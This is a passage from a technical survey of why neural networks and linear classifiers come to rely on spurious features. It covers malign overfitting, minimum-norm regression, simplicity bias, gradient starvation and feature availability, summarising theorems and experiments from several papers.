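The linear theorems so far concern the max-margin classifier, so a different training rule might seem to offer a way out. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no rule does, provided that it always fits the training data with a positive margin. Their data come from two environments $e$ that differ only in a number $\theta_e$ between $-1$ and $1$:

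$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal N\big(y\mu_c + y\,\theta_e\mu_s,\; \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The invariant direction $\mu_c$ and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ are perpendicular. *Robust error* is the highest error over all values of $\theta$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the error at a given $\theta$ is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\, w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$ and both are positive, then setting $\theta = -1$ makes the numerator zero or negative, and the classifier does no better than chance.

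The theorem applies to any two sample sizes above 65 and any small enough positive margin, with a restriction on $\theta_2$ when $\theta_1 = 1$. In each case, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which, with probability at least 99%, every learned classifier with that margin has a robust error of at least 50%. The probability is over random draws of the two directions and the data.

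In these settings, the classifier $w = \mu_c$ fits the training data without using $\mu_s$. But the learner isn't given $\mu_c$, and in a very high-dimensional space the data don't contain enough information to distinguish this classifier from others that fit equally well.

The proof first shows that only weights within the span of the training inputs matter. Any other component points in a direction that the learner chose without information about $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$, so it is almost perpendicular to both. The useful part of the weights therefore has the form $\sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. Giving all the examples from the first environment a positive margin requires a large enough total of their coefficients $\beta_i$. Each $y_i x_i$ from that environment contains $\mu_s$, so memorising the examples also adds the spurious direction. Apart from constants, Wald and colleagues obtain

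$$\frac{w\cdot\mu_s}{w\cdot\mu_c} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\|\mu_s\|^2}{\|\mu_c\|^2}\cdot\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{N_2}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sample sizes and $\gamma$ is the margin, scaled by the norm of the weights and the typical length of the noise. A larger first environment or a larger required margin strengthens the reliance. Equal sample sizes don't prevent it if the spurious signal is strong enough and $\theta_2$ is near zero.

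To avoid this problem, the algorithm does not require the final classifier to fit the training data. It splits the data from each environment in half. First, it averages $y x$ over one half of each environment, which gives two weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$. It then uses the other half to choose only two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and returns $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$. It chooses these numbers to maximise the scores for the correct labels while keeping the average score of examples with label $+1$ the same in both environments.

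Suppose $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$. Apart from sampling noise, the vectors are $w_1 = \mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2 = \mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. Equal average scores require $w\cdot\mu_s = 0$, which gives $v_1 = -0.5$ and $v_2 = 1$. The combination $w = v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$ is then $0.5\,\mu_c$, which has no spurious component. Two adjustable numbers are too few to memorise the held-out examples, so the constraint remains effective.

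Wald and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. Five established methods for learning invariant classifiers, including IRM, had better robust accuracy than ERM when the input had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, these methods began to fit all the training data, and their robust accuracy became the same as ERM's. The two-stage method learned robust classifiers in high dimensions without fitting all the training data.

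An experiment on Waterbirds penalised differences in the false negative rate between the two backgrounds. With about 1,000 random features or more, ordinary training fitted all the data and the penalty had no effect. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. The two-stage method requires an environment label for each training example, and the environments must differ in $\theta$.

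### Reliance without exceptions to memorise

Small norms can also favour a spurious feature when the data contain neither noise nor exceptions. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study linear regression in which both the target and the spurious feature are exact functions of the invariant features $z$:

$$y = \theta^{\star\top}z, \qquad s = \beta^{\star\top}z.$$

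There are fewer training examples than invariant features, so many sets of weights fit the data, and the learner chooses the set with the smallest norm. Let $t$ and $b$ be the parts of $\theta^\star$ and $\beta^\star$ that lie in the directions covered by the training examples. The learner then gives the spurious feature a weight of

$$w_s = \frac{t\cdot b}{1 + \|b\|^2}.$$

In the simplest example, $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z = (1, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit this example are $(2, 0)$, with squared norm 4. With $s$, they are $(1, 0)$ plus a weight of 1 on $s$, with squared norm 2. The model with $s$ therefore predicts $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$, which gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. The true weight is 2 and the model without $s$ gives it 0, so using $s$ reduces the error if $\alpha$ is between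 0 and 4 and increases it if $\alpha$ is below 0 or above 4.

The spurious feature therefore works as a guess about directions the data don't cover, and that guess can be good for one group and bad for another. If we add a third feature, give each $z_i$ a true weight of 2 and set $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, the same kind of training example leads to effective weights of 2 on $z_2$ and $-2$ on $z_3$. Removing $s$ then hurts groups that vary mostly in $z_2$ and helps those that vary mostly in $z_3$.

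Khani and Liang prove that even when the dataset is balanced so that $s$ and $y$ are independent, whether removing $s$ helps still depends on the distribution of $z$. Removing one of two spurious features can also increase the model's reliance on the other, whose weight rises from 2/3 to 1 in one of their examples.

They also trained networks with and without the spurious feature, using 1,000 labelled examples. In one task the input was two handwritten digits side by side, and the target was the left digit. The right digit was from the same class 90% of the time, and the network trained with the spurious feature received the right digit's label as an extra input. In the other task the target was whether a celebrity wore lipstick, and the extra input was whether the person wore earrings.

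| Test accuracy | With the spurious feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, overall | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Digits, labels agree | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits, labels differ | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| Lipstick, overall | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Lipstick, both lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick, earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |

On the digits, the differences shrank with more training data, which fits the theory because more examples cover more directions. But these tasks contain exceptions, such as people with earrings and no lipstick, so the networks may also have memorised some of them. The experiments do not separate the two mechanisms.

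### What the results assume

| | Invariant feature | Spurious feature | Dimension | Noise in the input | Classifiers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Noisy | Less noisy | Far above the number of examples | Needed for memorising | Max-margin |
| Puli and colleagues | Equals the label | Larger in scale | Large relative to the minority, possibly below the number of examples | Needed for memorising | Max-margin |
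| Wald and colleagues | A weak signal in an unknown direction | A stronger signal | Far above the number of examples | Needed for memorising | Any learned classifier with a positive margin |
| Khani and Liang | Determines the target | Computed from the invariant features | Above the number of examples | None | Minimum-norm regression |

Puli et al. object that the spurious feature in the data used by Sagawa et al. and Wald et al. still adds information about the label, so the Bayes-optimal classifier uses it too. This objection is fair for ordinary ERM but weaker for the reweighted experiments and the methods for learning invariant classifiers, because their objectives remove or penalise the advantage of using that information. Those methods failed once the models could fit all the training data.

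In all three results that involve memorising, the spurious feature has another advantage: less noise, a larger scale or a stronger signal. In the perpendicular-noise example with ten minority examples, reducing $B$ from 10 to 1 makes the contributions of shape and background almost equal, at 0.084 and 0.082. Error on new minority examples falls from almost 100% to about 50%. Memorisation can therefore reduce accuracy on these examples to chance without a difference in scale, but the classifier follows the background over the shape only if the background has an advantage.

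In a linear model, developers can remove a difference in scale by standardising the inputs. A deep network computes its own features from pixels, so the scale of a feature depends partly on the network. A larger scale gives a feature's weight larger gradients, so Puli and colleagues chose a large $B$ to imitate the way networks usually learn shortcuts first. Sagawa and colleagues note that a model might rely on the spurious feature instead of an accurate invariant one because the invariant one requires a more complex function, but their theorem does not cover this possibility.

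## Simplicity bias and how easily features are extracted

Recognising a cow by its outline takes a complicated function of the pixels, while a rough average of their colours is enough to tell grass from sand. Simplicity bias would lead gradient descent to learn the colours first and perhaps never learn the outline. This explanation assumes that networks tend to learn simple rules and that spurious features tend to be simpler than invariant ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested the first assumption and offered the second as a hypothesis. Both depend on what "simple" means, and researchers have defined it in different ways.

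### What "simple" means

Shah and colleagues define the complexity of a feature as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. A coordinate that is positive for cows and negative for camels needs one piece. In a *k-slab* coordinate, the two classes occupy $k$ alternating intervals, so the boundary needs $k-1$ pieces. For example, if camels lie at 0 and cows at −1 and 1, the coordinate is a three-slab and the classifier needs two thresholds.

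Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describe the trained model instead of the feature. Let $P$ project an input onto a few directions and $P_\perp$ onto all the others. A model $f$ has a low-dimensional dependence if

$$\text{pred}\, f(Px + P_\perp x') = \text{pred}\, f(x)$$

for almost all pairs of examples $x$ and $x'$. In other words, swapping in the rest of another picture rarely changes the answer. The definition also requires that a second model, trained only on the discarded directions, be about as accurate as the first. Otherwise the first model might have ignored nothing but noise.

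In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) use features that are functions of bits, and measure a feature's complexity by how long gradient training takes to learn it. A parity is the product of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the time to learn it grows exponentially with $d$. A staircase is the sign of $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d$. It takes only polynomial time to learn, because learning the short terms helps the network find the long ones.

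Parities show how far the definitions can diverge. The sum of $d$ signs determines their product, because both depend only on how many of the signs are negative. As the sum runs through its $d+1$ possible values, the product alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. Along the direction of the sum, a parity of ten bits is therefore an eleven-slab, which ten thresholds can separate. By piece count and training time, this parity is far more complex than a single bit, but a network that computed either would depend on only one direction of its input. Low-dimensional dependence therefore measures how much of the input a network ignores, not how complicated its rule is.

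Defining simplicity by training time has a different weakness. If "simple" means "quickly learned", networks learn simple features first by definition. Qiu and colleagues study a question this definition leaves open, which is how the presence of one feature changes the learning of another.

### Simplicity, availability and predictivity

A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in training. Hermann and colleagues separate this from its *availability*, meaning whatever makes a model use the feature more than its predictivity alone would justify. Simplicity is one of several sources of availability. Suppose shape and background are each a single number with the same sign as the label, and the background's number is ten times larger in magnitude. Both features need one linear piece and one direction, so they are equally simple by piece count and by low-dimensional dependence.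 The background is simpler only under the definition based on training time, because gradient descent learns the larger feature faster.

This definition of availability becomes circular if the only evidence that a background is available is that the network used it. Availability then can't explain why the network used the background. To avoid this, researchers have to vary availability while holding predictivity fixed, for example by changing a feature's size or the number of nonlinear steps needed to recover it.

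### When networks ignore the complex features

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which every coordinate is informative but one is simpler than the rest. They randomly rotated the inputs, so the networks did not receive the features in separate coordinates. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced the values of some features with values from other examples and measured the effect. The first two rows below give the AUC, which measures how well the network ranks examples (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The last row gives accuracy.

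| Simple feature | Complex features | Complex features replaced | Simple feature replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate | 49 or 249 five-slab coordinates | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One five-slab coordinate | 49 or 249 seven-slab coordinates | 1.00 | 0.49–0.50 |
| One linear coordinate, 95% accurate | Seven-slab coordinates | 94–95% | 50% |

The networks depended entirely on the simple feature. Replacing 249 complex features, each of which determined the label, did not change the distribution of the networks' scores. Four standard image networks were also trained on images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros paired with cars and ones with trucks. All four used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

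The last row is the most informative about spurious features. In that dataset, a tenth of the examples have a linear coordinate too close to zero to predict the label, and a classifier that uses only that coordinate gets half of those wrong. The slabs determine the label without error, so the Bayes-optimal classifier doesn't need the linear coordinate. There were enough examples to learn from the slabs, since the same networks reached 100% test accuracy when Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate. With the coordinate present, test accuracy stayed near 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay.

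Training accuracy in that experiment was between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks therefore fitted most of the examples that the linear coordinate misclassified, yet replacing the slabs made no difference on test data. They had probably memorised these examples, as in the previous section. The networks learned the linear coordinate as their general rule because it was simpler, and memorisation removed most of the training error that might have led them to use the slabs.

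Morwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images. They trained a network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 features computed by a pretrained image network. On Waterbirds, the network's predictions depended mostly on three directions in the feature space, and replacing everything else changed only 6.8% of them. A second network trained without those three directions was 89.9% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the first. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in many classes, predictions depended mostly on 150 directions, and the accuracies were 69.6% and 72.0%. The networks clearly left some useful information unused. But the experiment doesn't show whether the three Waterbirds directions describe the bird or the background, so it supports the premise about networks but not the one about spurious features.

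### Small margins and large margins

Shah and colleagues conclude that training finds classifiers with small margins, while Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a preference for large margins causes classifiers to rely on the background. These conclusions seem to contradict each other, but the two groups measure margins differently.

Shah and colleagues define the margin as the distance an input must move before the predicted label changes. If a classifier averages over all $d$ informative coordinates, an adversary has to alter many of them, and the distance grows as $\sqrt d$. If it uses only one coordinate, a change of about 1 is enough. The theorems about gradient descent instead measure the margin by comparing the score with the norm of the weights. The two measures agree for a linear classifier but can differ for a network.

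Morwani and colleagues prove that a network can ignore informative features when a simpler one is available. Their theorem covers very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It assumes that the features are independent given the label. One coordinate is linearly separable, with every example at least $\gamma \ge 1$ from zero, and any number of other coordinates are informative but not linearly separable. The max-margin network is then unique and uses only the linearly separable coordinate. Earlier work showed that gradient descent from a suitable starting point reaches the max-margin network if it converges.

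A small calculation shows why the extra features don't help. Suppose the total squared norm of the weights, averaged over the neurons as in the theorem, is fixed at 1. A network that uses a linear coordinate with values $\pm1$ achieves a margin of $\sqrt2/4 \approx 0.35$. One that uses a three-slab coordinate with values −1, 0 and 1 achieves at most 0.10, because it needs several units to bend the score up on both sides. If some neurons use the linear coordinate and others the slab, their shares of the norm must add up to 1, so the combined margin is a weighted average of the two and falls below 0.35. More slab coordinates only add terms of at most 0.10 to that average. A linear classifier does gain from spreading its weight, as in the ridge example with weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$, because there the squares of the weights count and not their sum over neurons.

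The condition on $\gamma$ matters because a linear coordinate with values of only $\pm0.1$ supplies a margin of 0.05, less than the slab's 0.10, so a max-margin network would not rely on it alone. Yet Shah and colleagues prove that a network can make almost no use of the slab even when the linear coordinate has a much smaller gap. Their data contain one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and $d-2$ coordinates of noise. After a constant number of gradient steps on the hinge loss, which is zero for every example with a margin of at least 1, the test error is already tiny. The weights on the linear coordinate are then roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab, which have hardly moved from their starting values.

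In that case the simplicity bias must come from the course of training rather than the final margin. At the start, the gradient on a weight depends largely on the average of the label times the feature. That average is 1 for the linear coordinate and zero for the three-slab coordinate, where cows at −1 cancel cows at 1 and camels at 0 contribute nothing. It is also zero for any other slab coordinate with an odd number of symmetrical intervals.

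Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, show that training a two-layer network with small initial weights and a slightly modified ReLU can either reach the largest possible margin or fall short of it, depending on the data. If the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every $x$ with label $y$ the set also contains $-x$ with label $-y$, training converges to a linear classifier with the largest possible margin. But for any linearly separable dataset, they can add three points that make training converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than a nonlinear one would have. The general theory for networks guarantees only that the weights approach a direction satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and that direction may not give the largest margin.

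The symmetric case also leaves out the competition between features that matters here, because a slab feature gives $x$ and $-x$ the same label and so cannot predict labels in a symmetric dataset.

A preference for large margins relative to the weights can produce a classifier with a small margin in input space if the simple feature separates the classes widely enough. When that feature separates them only narrowly, the network's reliance on it is evidence that the cause is what the network learns first rather than margin maximisation.

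### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature first can slow the learning of others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In its example, one feature appears in every member of a class and another in only some. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one already accounts for the examples that contain both.

This happens because, as described earlier, an example's pull on the weights shrinks as its margin grows. Under the log loss, the pull is the input multiplied by $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so the same factor scales every feature in the example. Once the background has raised the margin from 0 to 5, the pull towards shape is about 75 times weaker, even though the network has learned nothing about shape.

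An exactly solvable case shows the size of the effect. Let shape equal the label $y$ and the background equal $By$ on every example, and train from zero weights with the exponential loss. The margin at time $t$ is $\ln(1 + (1+B^2)t)$, and shape supplies a fraction $1/(1+B^2)$ of it. At $t = 100$, shape contributes 4.62 with no background, 2.65 if $B = 1$ and 0.69 if $B = 3$. The background slows the learning of shape only by reducing the error that drives it.

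Minority examples limit the starvation. When a cow is in front of sand, relying on the background lowers the margin, so the gradient stays large and keeps increasing the weight on shape. In the four-point dataset with $B = 1$, shape contributes 4.12 at $t = 100$ with a 10% minority, 3.20 with a 1% minority and 2.65 with none. When there are minority examples, the remaining effect is the statistical skew described earlier.

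Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turn this into a theorem about very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their parameters during training. They form a matrix with one row per training example, containing the gradient of the network's output multiplied by the label, and decompose it into singular vectors. Each singular vector is a feature $j$, its singular value $s_j$ is the feature's strength, and $z_j$ is the network's response to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

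$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where the star marks the end of training with a penalty on the weights. They prove that this holds for two features when feature $i$ is the stronger and the two are weakly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. If each feature had its own examples, strengthening one would leave the other unaffected.

Their illustration uses two crescents of points in the plane. When the crescents overlap horizontally, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. When they are shifted slightly apart, so that a vertical line can just separate them, the network learns a nearly vertical boundary that passes very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a change of optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

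To prevent starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues penalise the scores instead of the weights, using the term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat y\|^2$. The optimal margin of each example then no longer depends on the other examples. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is about 1.6 for every example. If a strong feature pushes some margins past 1.6 and leaves others short, the network has to use further features to even them out. On the crescents, this restored the curved boundary. But if shape and background agree on every training example, as in the case solved above, they form a single singular vector and so count as one feature. The penalty then does not shift weight from one to the other.

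Hermann and colleagues criticise "strength" in this theory for mixing predictivity with availability. But the singular value does not depend on the labels, because reversing an example's label only flips the sign of one row of the matrix. A feature's agreement with the label instead appears in the weights that the decomposition gives it on individual examples.

### A linear shortcut and an XOR signal

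LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a nonlinear network through training without treating it as nearly linear. The input has $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is $+1$ when the first two coordinates differ. This exclusive-or (XOR) function, a parity of two bits, determines the label completely. The third coordinate, the spurious feature, equals the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is $\lambda$. The other coordinates are noise.

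The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers on the log loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise them. Four neurons could compute the label exactly. Earlier work showed that such a network learns XOR from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, without a spurious feature.

The analysis tracks four parts of each neuron's input weights: the part along the correct XOR direction, the part along the opposite XOR direction, the weight on the spurious coordinate and the part along the noise. With learning rate $\eta$, training passes through these phases:

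| Phase | Approximate length in steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\ln d}\,/(\eta\sqrt d)$ | Each neuron's spurious weight takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | $\ln\ln d\,/\eta$ | The spurious weight grows exponentially and dominates the others |
| II | Most of training, up to order $\ln d\,/\eta$ | Growth of the spurious weight slows, and the XOR part stays suppressed |

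Phase Ia is short because the weights start small. In a random vector of length $\theta$, each coordinate is about $\theta/\sqrt d$. Because the label correlates with the spurious coordinate, each step changes that coordinate's weight by on the order of $\eta\theta$. If the weight starts with the wrong sign, about $1/(\eta\sqrt d)$ steps reverse it.

In Phase Ib, the XOR part also grows by a roughly constant percentage per step, but it gets a much smaller start. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ correlates with the label on its own. Only inputs near the point where a neuron switches on push it in the XOR direction, and these are rare at first. The constant push on the XOR part is therefore about $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the push on the spurious weight. Nothing suppresses the XOR part yet, but by the end of the phase the third coordinate determines nearly all the network's answers.

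Suppression begins in Phase II. The margins are now close to $+\bar\gamma$ in the majority and $-\bar\gamma$ in the minority, where $\bar\gamma$ depends on the squared spurious weights. The majority pulls the spurious weight up with a force of $(1-\lambda)\,\psi(-\bar\gamma)$ and the minority pulls it down with $\lambda\,\psi(\bar\gamma)$, where $\psi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Subtracting gives the rate of change,

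$$w_{\text{sp}}^{(t+1)} - w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\big(1 - \lambda - \psi(\bar\gamma^{(t)})\big).$$

Gradient starvation appears in this nonlinear network as a factor of $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ in the growth rate of the XOR part. This factor shrinks as $\bar\gamma$ rises.

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, the trained network's accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on the majority and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority. As $d$ grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. The network reaches these accuracies after about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR alone, so the spurious feature at least delays learning XOR. The theorem does not cover further training.

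It also requires the minority share to vanish, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\ln d$. The rate of change above shows that the spurious weight stops growing when $\psi(\bar\gamma) = 1-\lambda$, or $\bar\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. At this score, the confidence of a classifier that uses only the background matches its accuracy. The proof needs $\bar\gamma$ to reach about $\ln\ln d$, so $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ must be larger than that. Only Phase II needs this condition, since the analysis of Phase I holds for any fixed minority share below one half.

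The outcome seems to differ when the minority share is constant, though the evidence is preliminary. In simulations with $d = 100$ and ten neurons, the spurious weights first grew and then shrank when the minority was large enough, and several neurons learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps. Some neurons specialised in the signal and others in the spurious coordinate, which the network never fully unlearned. In a run with a 10% minority, the signal remained heavily suppressed.

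LaBonte and Muthukumar also solve an idealised version with a single neuron. The spurious weight settles at its ceiling, and the XOR part $w_{\text{sig}}$ then grows exponentially at the rate $R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ until it overtakes. If it starts at 0.01, their formula gives these times, in units of $1/\eta$ steps:

| Minority share | Growth rate $R$ | Time until the signal overtakes |
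|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

The absolute times mean little for a real network, but the trend connects the theorem with the simulations. When the minority is small, the delay grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and it becomes infinite when the minority disappears.

Experiments by Qiu and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on fresh examples whose label was a complex parity or staircase function. A simpler function, the spurious feature, matched the label on most examples. The network learned the invariant feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the invariant one caused some delay. Correlation had little effect up to a threshold, above which its effect rose steeply. The network eventually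 learned the invariant feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed on 99% of examples. With a limited dataset, however, the slower learning led to worse performance. Here too, separate groups of neurons carried the two features. In this setting, simplicity bias delays learning of the invariant feature, and the delay becomes a lasting failure only if training ends or the remaining gradient disappears before the network has fully learned it.

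With staircase functions, the network learned the spurious and invariant features at the same time, rather than the spurious one first, and the low-order terms of both emerged early. Methods that find minority examples by their high loss early in training assume that the two features are learned in clearly separate phases, and Qiu and colleagues constructed a case where such methods fail completely.

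### Conditions on the strength of the features

Other theories keep both features linear and ask how strong the spurious one must be to take the lead. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, write each input as an invariant vector $v_c$, a spurious vector $v_s$ and Gaussian noise. They rely on an earlier proof that a network with two layers behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. If the classes are balanced and the features agree with probability $p$, their formulas for the initial growth of each feature's contribution to the score have the ratio

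$$\frac{\text{spurious contribution}}{\text{invariant contribution}} = \frac{(2p-1)\,\|v_s\|^2}{\|v_c\|^2},$$

apart from small error terms.

The same product of correlation and strength appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, which states the condition as

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\alpha$ is the majority share and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the two features. The paper leaves the strengths undefined, but taking them as squared lengths recovers the ratio of Yang and colleagues. With a 90% majority, the spurious feature must be 1.25 times as strong, or about 12% longer. With a 60% majority it must be five times as strong. When the condition holds, there is a period at the start of training in which the average margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. The theorem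 covers only that period.

The XOR problem is an extreme case of the same pattern. A linear model gets nothing from $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the signal's strength is effectively zero, and any positive correlation is enough for the spurious coordinate to be learned first. This agrees with the analysis of Phase I, which needs no limit on the minority share.

Yang and colleagues then consider a later stage, after the near-linear model has converged. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as $R = \sigma/\|v\|$, the standard deviation of the noise divided by the length of the feature, and call features with a smaller ratio simpler. As the minority's share of the data approaches zero, the invariant feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the score of a majority example, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios of the spurious and invariant features. With $R_s = 0.02$ and $R_c = 0.2$,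 this bound is about 0.14, compared with a target score of 1.

This condition involves more than simplicity. Suppose each feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation $R$. If $R_c = 1$, shape alone is right only 84% of the time, so the invariant feature is partly informative and the Bayes-optimal classifier uses the background too. If $R_c = 0.2$, shape is almost never wrong, and the reliance on the background comes from the theorem's use of the squared loss, which penalises any variation in the score, even when every answer is correct. Predicting from shape alone gives an average loss of $R_c^2 = 0.04$. Predicting from the background alone gives $R_s^2 = 0.0004$ plus 4 times the fraction of minority examples, which is lower as long as the minority is below about 1%. In both cases using the background lowers the loss, so minimising the loss is enough to make gradient descent rely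 on it.

### Varying availability while holding predictivity fixed

Hermann and colleagues separate these influences better by comparing every model with the Bayes-optimal classifier. They embed the two correlated Gaussian features described earlier, a shortcut $z_s$ and an invariant feature $z_c$, in 100 dimensions. They then make a feature easier or harder to extract in two ways, neither of which changes how well it predicts the label. *Amplification* multiplies the feature by a factor before adding it to the input, which can represent a larger range of values or many copies of the same information. *Nesting* passes the feature through random layers of a network, so a model must undo several nonlinear steps to recover it.

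After training, they record the model's answers $\hat y = \pm1$ on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. On this symmetrical grid, their measure of reliance is equivalent to

$$\text{reliance} = \big|\overline{\hat y\,\text{sign}(z_s)}\big| - \big|\overline{\hat y\,\text{sign}(z_c)}\big|,$$

where the bars denote averages. It is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the invariant feature. Bias, as before, is the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. When the shortcut is 85% accurate, the weights worked out earlier give an optimal reliance of about −0.67. A model whose answers followed both features equally would therefore have a bias of 0.67. Positive bias at this setting means more use of the shortcut than the statistics justify, though the invariant feature may still matter more.

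When both features were 90% accurate, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less accurate. In a test with 64-fold amplification and an 85% accurate shortcut, bias increased with the number of layers. Bias was much larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in networks with linear units, which stayed close to the optimum. Nesting the invariant feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias, consistent with Shah and colleagues' results on slabs.

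Hermann and colleagues use a kernel argument to support the contrast between linear and nonlinear networks. Training a very wide two-layer network is approximately regression with a fixed *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. They assume little variation within each class and replace the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ its mean, which increases with predictivity. The linear kernel then has a single relevant function, proportional to $a_1\mu_1x_1 + a_2\mu_2x_2$. The ReLU kernel also has a second, quadratic function.

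They rescale each feature slightly and measure how much the direction of the prediction function changes. A linear network has only one relevant function, so rescaling can only multiply the prediction by a constant, and the network has no sensitivity to either feature. A ReLU network has two relevant functions, and rescaling changes their mixture. Its sensitivities to the two features first differ in the ninth derivative, and the difference has the sign of $a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$. The ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean. For features that are 90% and 85% accurate, the means are 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's amplification is 24% greater.

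The argument predicts the direction of the bias but not its size, and its definition of "unbiased" is narrow. Since $x_i = a_iz_i$, the linear kernel's prediction gives the underlying features weights of $a_1^2\mu_1$ and $a_2^2\mu_2$. If one of two equally predictive features is amplified twice as much as the other, its weight is four times as large. Under the theorem's definition, this network is still unbiased because further rescaling does not change the direction of the prediction. The experiments are better evidence that linear networks use features nearly optimally, since they measure reliance directly.

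The same effect appears in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each picture and used the shapes' colours as the two features. ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the shortcut's shape covered four times as many pixels as the other, the network was biased towards it even though its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animals in front of them, so this result gives some support to the second premise, that spurious features are easier to use, without relying on a judgement about complexity.

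On versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive of the label, making the background more predictive changed the network's accuracy far more than it changed the optimal classifier's. Hermann and colleagues infer that the background is more available than the bird, meaning easier for the network to extract. This result alone is weak evidence, because limited data and memorisation could also make a network rely on the background more than the optimal classifier does. They found stronger evidence by manipulating the images directly. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each made the network better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

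### When the invariant feature is already linear

Nagarajan and colleagues object that classifiers also fail when a linear boundary on the invariant feature is enough. This objection is correct when simplicity is measured by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary. In the slab and XOR tasks, the invariant feature is at a disadvantage because it needs more pieces, and the easy tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues are designed to remove that disadvantage.

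Availability partly explains why a network can prefer the background even when shape is no more complex. In most of Hermann and colleagues' experiments, both features are linear and differ only in amplification, yet nonlinear networks rely too much on the amplified one. The condition on strength times correlation also compares two linear features. A network can therefore favour the background because it is larger, covers more pixels or appears in more copies.

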